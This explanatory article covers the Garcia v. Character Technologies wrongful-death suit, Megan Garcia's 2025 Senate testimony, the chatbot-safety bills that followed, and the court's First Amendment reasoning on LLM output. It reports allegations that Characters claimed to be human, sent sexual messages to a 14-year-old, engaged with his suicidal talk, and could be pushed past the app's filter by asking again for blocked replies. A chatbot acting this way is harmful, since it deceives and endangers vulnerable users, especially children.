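# Megan Garcia's Senate testimony on Character.AI and the lawsuit over her son's death

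## Sewell Setzer's death and the lawsuit his mother filed

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, Florida, died by suicide on 28 February 2024. For ten months he had been chatting with invented personas on Character.AI, an app and website owned by the California start-up Character Technologies. His mother, Megan Garcia, holds the app responsible for his death. In October 2024 she filed a civil suit for wrongful death against the company, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. Garcia, a lawyer, later told a Senate subcommittee in *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025) that she was the first person in the United States to bring such a claim against an AI company over a suicide.

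A federal judge let most of the case proceed in May 2025. Google and Character Technologies agreed to settle before it reached a jury, according to the ABA Journal's *Google and chatbot maker settle lawsuit*. Most of the public detail about Sewell's use of the app therefore comes from Garcia's court filings and has not been tested at trial.

### How the app worked

Shazeer and De Freitas had developed conversational AI at Google before they founded Character Technologies in November 2021. They opened Character.AI to the public in September 2022. The app ran on a large language model (LLM), a system that learns patterns from huge amounts of text and produces replies by predicting which words come next. The company and users created its chatbot personas, called Characters, which included fictional people, celebrities, tutors and a practice job interviewer.

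Users could make a custom Character with a few minutes of typing. According to *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (Garcia, 2024), a user entered a name, a tagline, a short description, an opening greeting and a longer "definition", which was usually sample dialogue. The user then chose whether to make the Character public, share it by link, or keep it private. Users could also write a persona for themselves, which affected how Characters replied to them, though only the company knew by how much.

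A Character's creator wrote its greeting, and the LLM generated everything after that. Creators could not read other people's conversations with their Characters. Garcia's side spent about two hours testing whether Characters followed their creators' instructions. A tester whose account listed an age of 13 created a Character with instructions never to agree to tell a story, but it told one about Montana as soon as the tester asked. A second Character was instructed not to engage in any romantic or sexual behavior, but did so after a few exchanges.

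Two hours of testing by one party to a lawsuit cannot show how often this happened. The point still mattered legally because Section 230, a federal statute, shields online services from liability for content that someone else provides, and Garcia pleaded that the company itself provided what the Characters wrote.

The app also imitated human conversation. Its screens resembled an ordinary messaging service, and an ellipsis appeared before a reply, as though someone were typing. Replies included stutters and fillers such as "Uhm" and "Heh". Many Characters insisted they were real people when users asked. Each chat carried a disclaimer that the Characters' statements were made up, according to CBS News' *Florida mother files lawsuit against AI company over teen son's death*. But when the media executive Laurie Segall and her team asked one Character whether it was human, it replied that a human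 was sitting behind the screen.

Character.AI gave paying subscribers spoken voices for Characters in about November 2023, and everyone had them by March 2024. Garcia alleged that Sewell used this feature, but she inferred it from promotional emails the company sent him in January 2024. Two-way voice calls weren't available until June 2024, after his death.

The app was rated 12-plus until the summer of 2024. Garcia estimated that the rating changed to 17-plus in about July, based partly on App Store reviews in which children complained that they had lost access. She alleged that while Sewell was a user, the company did nothing to stop minors from using the app, not even asking them to confirm that they were 18. The app was free, and a $9.99 monthly subscription gave users faster replies, priority in the queue and early access to new features.

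Garcia cited that price as evidence that the company was really after data, above all the conversations of minors, which are hard for AI developers to obtain. With running costs of $30 million a month and roughly 139,000 subscribers, the company would have had to charge each subscriber about $215 a month to break even. These figures are also consistent with Shazeer's explanation in May 2023 that the company was starting with a premium tier and would earn more from consumers as the product improved.

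### The chronology Garcia alleged

Judge Anne Conway restated Garcia's chronology in her *Order* (2025) for the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Sewell began using Character.AI on 14 April 2023, two weeks after his fourteenth birthday. He talked mostly with Characters modeled on figures from *Game of Thrones*, especially one named Daenerys Targaryen, and also with Characters that posed as a teacher and a licensed therapist. Garcia alleged that several of these Characters engaged him in sexual conversation even though he had made clear in his chats that he was a minor.

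By May or June he had withdrawn from his family, was spending more time alone in his room and had quit his school's junior varsity basketball team. Later that year he bought the paid subscription. He began doing worse at school, and his parents arranged for him to see a therapist, whom he met five times in November and December. The therapist did not know he was using Character.AI, thought social media was causing his problems, and recommended that he spend less time on it. Garcia alleged that his parents did not know what the app was doing either.

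Garcia's complaint cited the therapist's view that some kind of addiction lay behind Sewell's decline as evidence that the app had caused it. The therapist's opinion offers limited support for that claim because it concerned other products. The timing is stronger evidence, since by Garcia's account the decline followed within weeks of his first use, but timing alone cannot rule out other causes.

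She also alleged that Sewell wrote to the Daenerys Character about suicidal thoughts, and that its replies repeatedly returned to the subject. On 23 February 2024, after he got into trouble at school, his parents took away his phone until the end of the school year. He found it on 28 February and promised the Character in a message that he would come home to it. The reply urged him to do so as soon as possible. He asked what would happen if he came right then, and the next reply urged him to come. He died that evening.

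Neither of those replies mentions suicide. Garcia argued that they encouraged it, and to judge that claim a jury would have had to decide what "home" had come to mean to a 14-year-old after months of such conversation.

The court's order dates this last exchange to 28 February 2025. The year is a misprint, because Garcia had filed her suit four months earlier.

### The lawsuit

Garcia filed *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, No. 6:24-cv-01903, on 22 October 2024 in the Orlando division of the federal court for the Middle District of Florida. The Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project represented her. In a press release from the Tech Justice Law Project, its director, Meetali Jain, said that on Character.AI "the platform itself is the predator," unlike in earlier disputes over social media, where the danger often comes from other users.

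The first complaint named Character Technologies, Shazeer, De Freitas, Google and Google's parent company, Alphabet. Garcia amended it on 9 November 2024, and the court ruled on that version. A third version, filed on 1 July 2025, added Sewell's father, Sewell Setzer Jr., as a plaintiff, dropped Alphabet, and left out claims that the court had dismissed or the parties had agreed to withdraw. It also gave more detail about Google's alleged help and the app's technical design, according to MLex's *Florida parents file amended US complaint against Character Technologies, Google* (2025). Shazeer's lawyers counted ten claims in this version, seven of them against him.

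Across the three versions, the claims and theories of liability came to this:

- Strict product liability makes a manufacturer answer for harm from a defective product without proof of carelessness, and Garcia alleged that the app's design was defective.
- A second strict liability claim alleged that the defendants knew of dangers to children and failed to warn users or parents.
- The negligent design claim alleged that a reasonable company would have built a safer app.
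- The negligent failure-to-warn claim alleged that a reasonable company would have told minors and their parents about the risks.
- Negligence per se treats the breach of a protective statute as carelessness in itself, and Garcia relied on a Florida law against simulating sexual activity online for a viewer under 16.
- The claim under Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act alleged that the company misled users with Characters that passed for real people, some of them supposedly licensed therapists.
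- Unjust enrichment alleged that the defendants kept the benefit of Sewell's fees and personal data without giving fair value for them.
- Intentional infliction of emotional distress alleged that the defendants' conduct was outrageous and caused Garcia severe suffering.
- The wrongful death claim sought to hold the defendants liable for the death itself.
- The survivor action sought damages for the injuries that led to Sewell's death, including medical and funeral costs and the loss to his survivors.
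- Loss of filial consortium is a parent's claim for the loss of a child's companionship.
- Aiding and abetting alleged that Google knowingly gave substantial help to Character Technologies' wrongdoing.

Most of these claims concern how the company built and sold the app. In a March 2025 filing quoted in Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*, Garcia argued that the issue was "not simply" that a chatbot had sent her son sexual material and encouraged his suicide, but that the defendants had designed a chatbot they knew, or should have known, would do such things.

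Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Garcia asked for unspecified damages, a court-ordered warning that the platform was unsuitable for minors, and limits on the company's collection and use of minors' data. The original complaint also sought "algorithmic disgorgement", a remedy that makes a company give up models it built from data it had no right to use.

### The company's first response

Character Technologies posted its condolences on X on 23 October 2024, the day after the filing, and linked to a list of safety changes. TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations* described them. The app would show a pop-up directing users to a crisis line when it detected words suggesting suicide or self-harm. It would also show a notice after an hour's use and more prominent disclaimers that Characters are not real people. The company also promised better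 filtering of inappropriate content, especially for users under 18, and said it had removed a group of Characters that broke its rules.

Jerry Ruoti, the company's head of trust and safety, told CBS News that the app already had protections against sexual content and self-harm. He added that the app was then the same for users of all ages and that stricter features for minors would come "imminently". Segall was unconvinced because her team had tested the app by expressing a wish to self-harm, and as of the previous week no crisis resources had appeared. Google denied any role in developing Character.AI.

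By December 2024 Character.AI had one LLM for adults and another for teenagers, which a spokesperson described to CBS News as "more conservative". Garcia told CNN (2024) that the company's changes were "too little, too late" and that children should not be on the app at all.

Ruoti also disputed part of the evidence. Users could edit a Character's replies, and he said the company's investigation had confirmed that Sewell rewrote a number of them to make them explicit. He said "the most sexually graphic responses were not originated by the Character". Ruoti was an executive speaking on the record, but his company was a defendant with sole access to the full logs, and it published none of them with his statement.

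Garcia had anticipated this argument in her complaint, which noted that the word "edited" appears beneath an altered reply and that some of Sewell's conversations carried that label. She said she could not tell whether the original replies had been milder or worse. To her knowledge, no screenshot in the complaint had been edited unless the label was visible. Even if Ruoti's statement is entirely correct, it covers only the most explicit messages, not the replies about suicide, the last exchange, or Garcia's objection that the app let a 14-year-old have such conversations at all.

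### Why the court's facts are allegations

In January 2025 the defendants filed motions to dismiss, which are requests to end a case before the parties have gathered or presented evidence. In deciding such a motion, the court assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, draws reasonable inferences in her favor, and considers whether those facts would plausibly make the defendants liable. It does not assume her legal conclusions are true, so she cannot defeat the motion merely by calling a product defective or a company negligent.

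Conway heard argument on 28 April 2025, and the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida issued her order the following month. She stated at the outset that she took the background facts from Garcia's amended complaint. The order's statement that Sewell "became addicted to the app" therefore restates Garcia's allegation and is not a finding by the court.

Conway dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress even on those generous terms. Florida law typically requires offensive physical contact for such a claim. It also requires that the conduct be aimed at the plaintiff, or that she be present when it happens to her child, and by Garcia's own account she had known nothing of the conversations. Conway let the other claims go forward against Character Technologies and Google, declining at that stage to accept the defendants' First Amendment defense. She allowed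 the founders to renew their objection that a Florida court had no jurisdiction over them.

Little in the surviving claims had been established. For example, Garcia alleged that Google had obtained access to her son's data. Conway accepted this for the purposes of the motion, but observed that "discovery may reveal such to be untrue". Discovery is the stage at which each side must hand over its evidence.

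## What Garcia told the Senate and what she asked for

On 16 September 2025, while her lawsuit was pending, Garcia testified before the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism. Its chair, Missouri Republican Josh Hawley, swore in five witnesses, according to the transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025). Garcia was one of three parents who testified. The other two were a Texas mother, who appeared as Jane Doe and was also suing Character Technologies, and Matthew Raine, whose 16-year-old son Adam had died by suicide after months of talking to ChatGPT. The remaining witnesses were Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a child-safety nonprofit, and Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association.

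No company testified. Hawley said he had invited company representatives, and he named Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. *After child's trauma, chatbot maker allegedly forced mom to arbitration* (Belanger, 2025) quoted a Character Technologies spokesperson who said the company had no record of an invitation. In a statement in Axios' *Grieving parents press Congress to act on AI chatbots* (2025), the company said that earlier that year it had given senators on the committee information they requested. None of the seven senators present challenged Garcia's account, so the company's side has to come from its court papers and comments to the press.

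Garcia testified under oath, but she knew first-hand only how her son had behaved and what she had been allowed to read. She based her claims about the company's intentions on podcast interviews, press reports and her lawyers' filings.

### Her case against the company

Garcia's broadest charge was that Character Technologies built its Characters to make children emotionally dependent, because dependence keeps them on the app. In her written statement she listed humanlike mannerisms, constant validation, long conversations, possessiveness, and a memory that captures a psychological profile of the child. She cited press reports that users average more than two hours a day on the app, and a 2025 report by the campaign group ParentsTogether Action on children's accounts. She also said that Shazeer, in a February 2023 podcast, described the app as designed to "replace your mom". She wrote that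 he had "bragged" about this but told the senators he had "joked", which is weaker evidence of a design goal.

The two experts supported her in general terms. Prinstein said that adolescents are unusually sensitive to social feedback and not yet good at stopping themselves, which makes an endlessly agreeable chatbot hard to leave. He also told Senator Katie Britt that the long-term effects of AI need much more research. Torney ranked Character.AI with Meta's chatbot among the worst products, but the detailed test results he read out were for Meta's. Garcia told Senator Richard Durbin that Sewell had lost interest in hiking and fishing, which he loved, and in playing with his little brothers. Asked about the hearing, Character.AI's spokesperson pointed Belanger to the disclaimers in every chat.

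Garcia called the sexual messages Sewell received "sexual abuse, plain and simple" and said an adult who sent them to a child would be in prison. She attached examples to her written statement. When Senator Amy Klobuchar asked why companies let chatbots send such messages, Garcia said she believed the companies wanted engagement, since teenagers are curious about sex and chatbots often raise the subject and keep them talking. She cited no internal company document for this.

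She also said the company defended such abuse as a "product feature". Her source was an interview Shazeer gave in September 2023, five months before Sewell died, so Shazeer cannot have been defending the company's conduct toward him. Nobody at the hearing raised the company's claim that Sewell had edited the most explicit replies himself.

Third, Garcia said that nothing on the platform interrupted Sewell when he wrote about suicide. She said that no chatbot told him it was an AI and that he should talk to a person, and that the platform had no way of alerting an adult. The company had said in 2024 that it already had protections against self-harm content. After the hearing, its spokesperson pointed to measures introduced after Sewell's death, including a version for under-18s and a feature for parents called Parental Insights.

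Garcia thought the newer measures were weak as well. In written answers to Senator Cory Booker, she said, based on complaints filed by other families, that when Character.AI's filter blocks a reply, a child can keep asking for another until one gets through (Garcia, 2025). She also argued that the obstacle was legal risk, since developers already detect and block requests that might infringe copyright and could do the same for conversations about self-harm.

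Finally, Garcia accused the founders of putting speed before safety. She quoted Shazeer saying on a podcast in April 2023 that the plan was to "build this thing and launch as fast as we can". Her lawyers expanded on this in a brief of 8 September 2025, noting that Shazeer had co-written a 2022 paper on LaMDA, Google's conversational model, which listed safety as the first challenge in building such a system. They argued that he knew the risks and left Google to escape its caution.

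Shazeer denied this. In an August 2025 declaration under penalty of perjury, he said he co-founded the company because he saw an opportunity to advance generative AI. His lawyers wrote that safety concerns and Google's policies had nothing to do with his leaving. He acknowledged in his deposition that he was the speaker in the podcast. His remarks are good evidence that he wanted to move fast, but they don't show what testing the company did or skipped before it opened the app to children.

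### The dispute over Sewell's last messages

Garcia testified that Sewell made "other heartbreaking statements" in the minutes before he died, which her lawyers had reviewed. She said she could not see them herself because Character Technologies claimed they were confidential trade secrets. She said the company was using her child's most private data both to train its products and to shield itself from accountability.

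Garcia's written statement cites page 19 of her lawyers' 8 September brief opposing Shazeer's attempt to leave the case. (The footnote calls the brief Exhibit B, but it is attached under Exhibit D.) On that page, the lawyers describe a message Sewell sent to a Character minutes before he died as their most significant evidence so far that the app caused his death. The message is redacted, as are the lawyers' quotations from Shazeer's deposition about it.

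The brief therefore supports Garcia's claims that the message exists and that the public cannot read it. It does not settle her third claim, because the page does not identify who asked for the redaction or mention trade secrets.

The company contradicted her the next day, when its spokesperson told Belanger that it had never denied Garcia access to her son's chat logs and suggested that she should have his last chat. Meetali Jain, one of Garcia's lawyers, replied that the testimony was accurate and that only the legal team could see the last chats at that point.

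Both accounts could be true if the company gave the logs to Garcia's lawyers on terms that stopped them from showing her. Knowing the terms would settle the question, but neither side described them to Belanger. Jain's reply makes it unlikely that Garcia could have read the messages just by asking her lawyers. Raine, by contrast, had found his son Adam's conversations on Adam's phone.

### From six requests to a ban for minors

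Garcia ended her written statement with six requests to Congress. She left the list out of her spoken testimony and urged the senators to act quickly. Britt then asked each witness to name one thing companies or Congress should do.

Garcia said Congress should stop companies from testing products on children and could force them to release their research. She said chatbots in their current form were not safe for children, and that companies should verify ages so that nobody under 18 could use them. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quoted this answer in its report on the hearing. Her answer went well beyond her written statement, which asked for age checks and a ban on romantic output to children. Such a ban would matter most if some children were still using the product.

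Her answers to Booker, which her lawyers signed and which begin on page 638 of the printed hearing, were softer on this point. She said that products nobody had independently found safe for children should check ages and obtain verifiable parental consent before minors use them. That would let a 14-year-old use an unproven chatbot if a parent agreed. But in the same answers she went further, saying that developers who could not show that their products do not facilitate death should not launch them, and should recall any already on the market. The two positions are hard to reconcile, and she did not say which should prevail.

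In her answers, Garcia also explained what she meant by crisis protocols. She said a developer should stop exchanges about self-harm, contact rescue services when a user is in crisis, and immediately tell any parent whose account is linked to the child's. She also said the developer should keep no record of a user's mental health. She conceded that cutting off a conversation could make a person in crisis feel worse, but argued that the product should never enter such a conversation.

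Garcia had little faith in parental controls, which she thought shifted a manufacturer's work onto families. She cited ChatGPT's new controls, which a *Washington Post* columnist had bypassed in minutes. When he tested the alerts for a child in crisis, the email to the parent arrived about 24 hours later.

### Where the requests stood in late 2026

Garcia first asked Congress to protect state product liability and consumer protection laws, which her suit depended on. Those laws were at risk of federal preemption, in which a federal statute overrides state law. Klobuchar told the witnesses that some senators had proposed to stop states from regulating AI. Garcia and Raine opposed the idea, and no witness defended it.

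States were still working on chatbot legislation a year later. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, put the number of state chatbot safety bills at nearly 100 by August. Writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, she warned that a patchwork of state rules would make compliance harder and do little to protect children. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reported in September that technology companies were trying to write those rules to exempt some of their key products. The lobbying suggests that the companies expected state law to remain in force.

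Durbin told the hearing that he was working on the AI LEAD Act, which would create a federal right to sue AI companies for harm caused by their systems. As of June 2026, Congress had still left a "policy vacuum" on chatbot safeguards for minors, according to PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026).

In her answers to Booker, Garcia also asked for a ban on forced arbitration in cases involving children. Doe had testified that Character Technologies forced her family into arbitration under terms that capped its liability at $100. The company denied that it had ever offered her $100 or claimed such a cap. Jain pointed to the company's terms of service, which limited liability to $100 or the amount the user had paid, whichever was greater.

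Garcia's second request was a ban on "romantic or sensual" output to children. The phrase matches Meta's leaked internal guidelines, which Hawley read aloud at the hearing, though Garcia's complaint was against Character.AI. The GUARD Act, which Hawley championed, goes further than her written request and comes close to what she told Britt. It would ban companion chatbots for anyone under 18, prohibit all chatbots from pushing explicit material to minors or encouraging self-harm, and require them to disclose that they are not human. A Senate committee approved it 22–0 in spring 2026, according to Fox News' *Mother pushes for online safety after son dies by suicide*. Hawley then pressed the Republican leader, John Thune, for a vote of the full Senate.

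Fox News also reported that Garcia "testified Thursday", the day of that vote. This is probably a mistake, most likely because the outlet drew on earlier statements. It quoted her as saying that chatbots had "manipulated and sexually groomed" her son, which is the wording of her written statement from September 2025. (In the hearing room she said "exploited".) Its quotations from the other families also match what they said in 2025, and committees do not normally hear witnesses when they meet to vote on a bill. Fox credited the families' testimony with driving the vote, but the only senator it quoted was Hawley, the bill's champion.

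Two other senators, Andy Kim and Jon Husted, introduced a narrower bill in July 2026, ten months after the hearing. It would prohibit AI companion chatbots from having romantic interactions with children and from encouraging self-harm, and would require safeguards for parents, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026).

Third, Garcia asked for age assurance, safety testing and crisis protocols. Congress was divided over how far to go. The House passed its own package of child safety bills on 29 June 2026 (PYMNTS, *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects*, 2026). On 5 August a Senate committee unanimously approved the Kids Online Safety Act (Hagen, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*, 2026). Its sponsor, Richard Blumenthal, had said at the 2025 hearing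 that the act would impose a duty of care on technology companies, and had suggested adding chatbot measures to it.

The committee advanced four proposals that day, some of which covered chatbots. Several senators had called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. The two chambers still had to agree on a text.

Ambrose argued against age verification and blanket bans, which she regarded as failed ideas carried over from social media. She preferred parental controls, industry standards and safeguards aimed at documented harms, so that children would not lose access to useful tools. Garcia's objection to parental controls applies to Ambrose's proposal. By Garcia's account, she knew to guard Sewell against social media but had no idea that AI chatbots were a danger.

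In late October 2025, before Congress acted, Character Technologies announced that it would end open-ended chats with Characters for users under 18 by 25 November and introduce age assurance to enforce the change. This was close to what Garcia had told Britt she wanted. The announcement came about six weeks after the hearing, but the company was also facing several lawsuits, Hawley's demand for documents and a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into companion chatbots. The timing does not show which of these influenced the decision most.

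Garcia's fourth request was that companies should not be able to cite trade secrets to withhold children's data from their parents. When Klobuchar asked whether parents should have a right to know that a child is using a chatbot and whether the conversations show danger, she said yes. The bills of 2026 dealt mainly with parents' control over a living child's use. The SAFE KIDS Act, which John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced in June, is meant to provide "parental empowerment", according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). Garcia needed a right to obtain her son's last messages after his death, which parental controls would not have given her.

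Fifth, Garcia asked Congress to make clear that the First Amendment is no defense for exploiting children through AI. Congress can do only part of this, because courts decide what the First Amendment protects and can strike down a statute that violates it. The judge in Garcia's case had declined to accept the defense at an early stage, but it could still be raised later. Prinstein suggested a way around the problem. He told senators that the harm lay in how chatbots keep children engaged and pass for human, not in what they write. A law aimed at those functions might be easier to defend than one aimed at particular words. The IAPP noted that state laws on age verification and limits for online platforms had survived legal challenges.

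Garcia's last request, that Congress continue its investigations, got the quickest response. Two days after the hearing, Hawley demanded that Character.AI, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Snap provide documents about their chatbot policies by 17 October 2025. He cited the three parents' testimony in his letters, which appear in the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025). This is the clearest case of official action that drew on Garcia's testimony, although Hawley had begun investigating Meta the month before. He offered to discuss confidentiality terms for material the companies considered proprietary. Their replies do not appear to be public.

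## Whether a chatbot's words are protected speech

The defense that Garcia later asked Congress to rule out, the First Amendment, was the main one in the motions to dismiss. The amendment restrains government, but it also limits private lawsuits, because a court that awards damages for speech uses government power to punish it. The defendants argued that it barred every one of her claims. Their argument had four steps:

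1. People have a right to receive speech, as well as a right to speak.
2. Character Technologies may assert that right on behalf of its users.
3. What a Character writes is speech.
4. The First Amendment protects that speech even if it led to a death, so the claims fail.

In an order signed on 20 May 2025 and filed the next day, Judge Conway accepted that users have a right to receive speech and that the company could assert that right for them. But she was "not prepared to hold" that a Character's output is speech "at this stage", so she did not decide whether speech protection would defeat the claims.

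### The company's appeal to its users' rights

The defendants relied on listeners' rights, the interest of an audience in receiving speech, rather than claiming their own right to speak, as companies defending their words usually do. Eric Goldman's blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* offers a likely reason. Goldman, a law professor, thought this approach let the defendants avoid saying who had published the Characters' words, which would help them if someone sued for defamation. He also thought it gave up some of their best arguments.

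Courts don't normally let one party assert another's rights. The usual exception requires a close relationship with the rights holders and some obstacle to their defending the right themselves. Judges have applied it generously to sellers. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the Supreme Court let a beer vendor challenge, on behalf of young men, an Oklahoma law that allowed women to buy weak beer at 18 but men only at 21. In the order from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, Conway reasoned that Character Technologies was in a similar position because Garcia's suit sought to restrict its distribution of the app to its users.

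The comparison is a little strained, because the vendor's customers wanted the beer, whereas Garcia was suing on behalf of a dead user's estate. The company could answer that it was defending its other users. Goldman, who opposed the ruling, still admitted he was "extremely uncomfortable" celebrating a right to receive speech when the listener had allegedly become addicted and harmed himself.

### Why Conway did not call the output speech

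The right to receive speech could help the defendants only if a Character's output was speech, and Conway required them to show that it was. They relied mainly on two analogies, comparing talking to a Character with talking to a computer-controlled figure in a video game or to other people on social media. The Supreme Court had protected video games in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) and social media platforms' editorial choices in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024).

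Conway found that the defendants had merely asserted that Character.AI resembled games or social media, when they needed to explain how. In *Brown*, the Court protected games because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue, plot and music, and through the player's interaction with a virtual world. In *Moody*, it reasoned that a platform expresses something when it compiles other people's posts into a product of its own. Conway wrote that the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech".

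Garcia had argued that expression is protected only if there is intention behind it. The company replied that its Characters produced "pure speech", so the court did not need to look for an intended message, according to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*. The intention requirement comes from a test for whether conduct, such as flag burning, is enough like speech to be protected.

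Conway agreed with the company that the test was designed for conduct. But she concluded that if conduct is protected because it is expressive, speech must also be expressive to be protected, which helped Garcia. The speech has to communicate something, even if it has no clear message.

Conway then turned to Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurrence in *Moody*, which no other justice joined. Barrett wrote that when a platform builds an algorithm to remove posts supporting a particular position, the algorithm carries out a human choice. She asked, but did not answer, whether a human being has made an expressive choice when a platform tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and leaves an LLM to decide which ones qualify. Conway wrote that Character.AI's output seemed closer to the LLM example, but she went no further at that early stage of the case.

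### One sentence from three sources

A novelist could write the harmless sentence "The snow will be gone by morning" for a character in a book. A scriptwriter could write it for a video game figure who says it when the player opens a certain door. An LLM could generate it as a Character's reply.

The novelist and the scriptwriter both chose their words and meant something by them, although software determined when the player would hear the scriptwriter's. Nobody chose the LLM's sentence. Developers selected the training data and tuned the model, someone described the Character's personality, and the user typed the message that prompted the reply, but none of them knew this sentence would appear.

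It makes little difference to the reader whether a person or an LLM wrote a sentence. The words mean the same thing, and someone who saw only the sentence could not tell which wrote it. Character.AI mixes the two in a single chat, where a Character's creator writes the greeting and the LLM writes the next line. Readers may well care whether there is a person behind the words, especially if a Character claims to be human, but that is a complaint about deception, which human speakers also engage in.

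The dispute therefore depends on whether speech needs a speaker. The LLM's sentence is covered if listeners have a right to any intelligible words, but it may not be if they have a right only to words that somebody uses to express something. Conway focused on the listener when she decided who could assert the right, but on the speaker when she asked whether there was any speech. *The Listener's First Amendment*, an article in a student law journal, points out the awkward result that the company could assert a right to receive speech that the court "would not yet call speech".

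Corbin Barthold of NetChoice, a technology trade group, argued for listeners' rights at a panel held by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026). He said that Aristotle has no First Amendment rights, but Americans have a right to read him. The example shows that an author need not have constitutional rights, but Aristotle chose his words, so it doesn't establish that a chatbot's output is protected too.

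### The critics' case

Goldman first objected that speech means stringing words together. He thought Conway should have asked who was speaking. He was right about her phrasing, which seems to imply that words might not be speech at all. But his question is close to the one she took from Barrett, which the defendants had avoided answering.

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE, 2025), a free speech group, argued in a brief of 23 June that an LLM's output expresses the choices of both its developer and its user. Developers select training material and fine-tune the model to produce the replies they want, and users steer it with their messages. FIRE compared this to *Hurley* (1995), in which the Supreme Court held that parade organizers express themselves by choosing who marches. It also supported its argument with the allegation in Garcia's own complaint that the company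 programmed, trained and controlled every Character.

Matthew Bergman, one of the families' lawyers, gave the opposing view in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025), saying that developers set some rough parameters and then the chatbot is "on its own". The small tests in Garcia's complaint, in which Characters ignored their creators' instructions, fit that description. Developers also don't approve each reply, unlike parade organizers, who approve each group that marches. But stressing that nobody controlled the replies made it harder for Garcia to describe them as the company's own words.

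FIRE, Goldman and the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, objected to Conway's use of Barrett's concurrence. FIRE correctly noted that Barrett wrote only for herself and said only that the First Amendment implications "might" be different. But Conway called the opinion instructive, not binding, and had no higher court ruling on LLM output to follow.

AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) raises a more serious problem. Barrett was asking about platforms' decisions to promote or remove other people's posts. Garcia's case concerned newly written words and their readers' rights, so AEI found it odd to look for a human editor. Conway could reply that Barrett's doubt about human choice applies equally when an LLM writes the words. But she would still have to explain why the absence of a human choice matters to a reader's right, which her order does not do.

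AEI also thought *Brown* settled the question. Algorithms have long controlled the figures in video games, and readers of choose-your-own-adventure books decide where the plot goes, yet both are protected. FIRE added that the Daenerys Character came from an obviously expressive work, and that a court would surely protect fan fiction about her or an actor dressed as her. These examples show that a work can be interactive and still be protected. But in each of them a person wrote the possible scenes or spoke the lines, and *Brown* did not involve a game whose dialogue nobody had written.

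Goldman and FIRE both wished Conway had considered *Angelilli v. Activision Blizzard*, an Illinois federal ruling from April 2025. The judge there rejected claims that video games had addicted players, reasoning that the algorithms generated words and images that their human creators intended. Whether an LLM's creators intend the words it generates is in dispute.

FIRE's argument from defamation law is harder to dismiss. People have sued AI companies over false statements that LLMs produced about them, and a defamatory statement has to be speech. If LLM output isn't speech, those suits should fail automatically. But to use this argument, the companies must accept that they can be sued over their chatbots' words, and by Goldman's account the defendants were trying to avoid that position.

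Finally, FIRE warned of censorship. It asked whether, if LLM output is not speech, the government could ban chatbots from criticizing officials or make them erase the Tuskegee Airmen, the Black American pilots of the Second World War, from a student's history project. Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center told the September 2026 panel that government control of viewpoints was probably the greatest danger. But she rejected both extremes, saying that some of what developers do is expressive and much of it is not.

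A court could follow Iorio and protect chatbots from political censorship while allowing some lawsuits over harm to children. But Conway's reasoning offers little help in distinguishing the two, because if a Character's reply to a teenager involves no human choice, neither does a chatbot's answer about the Tuskegee Airmen.

### The defenders' case

Garcia's lawyers welcomed the order in the Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025) and described the output as words that an LLM strings together by probability, without the human intention that expression requires. AI researchers including Emily Bender wrote in 2021 that LLM text has no communicative intent behind it, and Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* cites their view in support of the same conclusion. The company replied that the intention test applies to conduct, not words, and Conway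 agreed on that narrow point. The argument about the speaker's intention also doesn't address the listener's claim.

A law clinic at the University of Colorado filed an amicus brief, a submission from someone outside the case, on 31 March 2025. The clinic represented three youth organizations: Encode, Design It For Us and Young People's Alliance. Grigic's *TLPC Files Amicus Brief in First U.S. Case* explains that the clinic drew an analogy with copyright law, which does not protect material that no human created. The clinic argued that the First Amendment likewise should not protect LLM output.

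The comparison with copyright is weak because copyright and the First Amendment have different purposes. Copyright gives authors control over their work, so it makes sense to require an author. The First Amendment also protects readers, who have a right to read many works that nobody owns.

The clinic's stronger argument was that the court needed evidence before it could rule. FIRE called the status of LLM output a question of pure law, but its argument depended on facts about how developers train and tune a model, and how far those choices shape a particular reply. Engineers' testimony and training records could have shown whether FIRE was right about those facts. A court would need much less of this evidence if it considered only the listener, who receives the same words however the model works.

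### Whether protection would have ended the case

Even if Conway had ruled that the chatbot's output was speech, the defendants would still have had to show that the First Amendment defeated Garcia's claims. In their motion, quoted by Futurism, they argued that the amendment protects "allegedly harmful speech, including speech allegedly resulting in suicide."

A good deal of precedent supported the defendants. Courts have repeatedly refused to make broadcasters, publishers and musicians pay for what an audience member did after watching, reading or listening. In *Zamora v. Columbia Broadcasting System* (1979), for example, a federal court in Florida rejected a claim that a boy's "addiction" to television violence had led him to commit violence.

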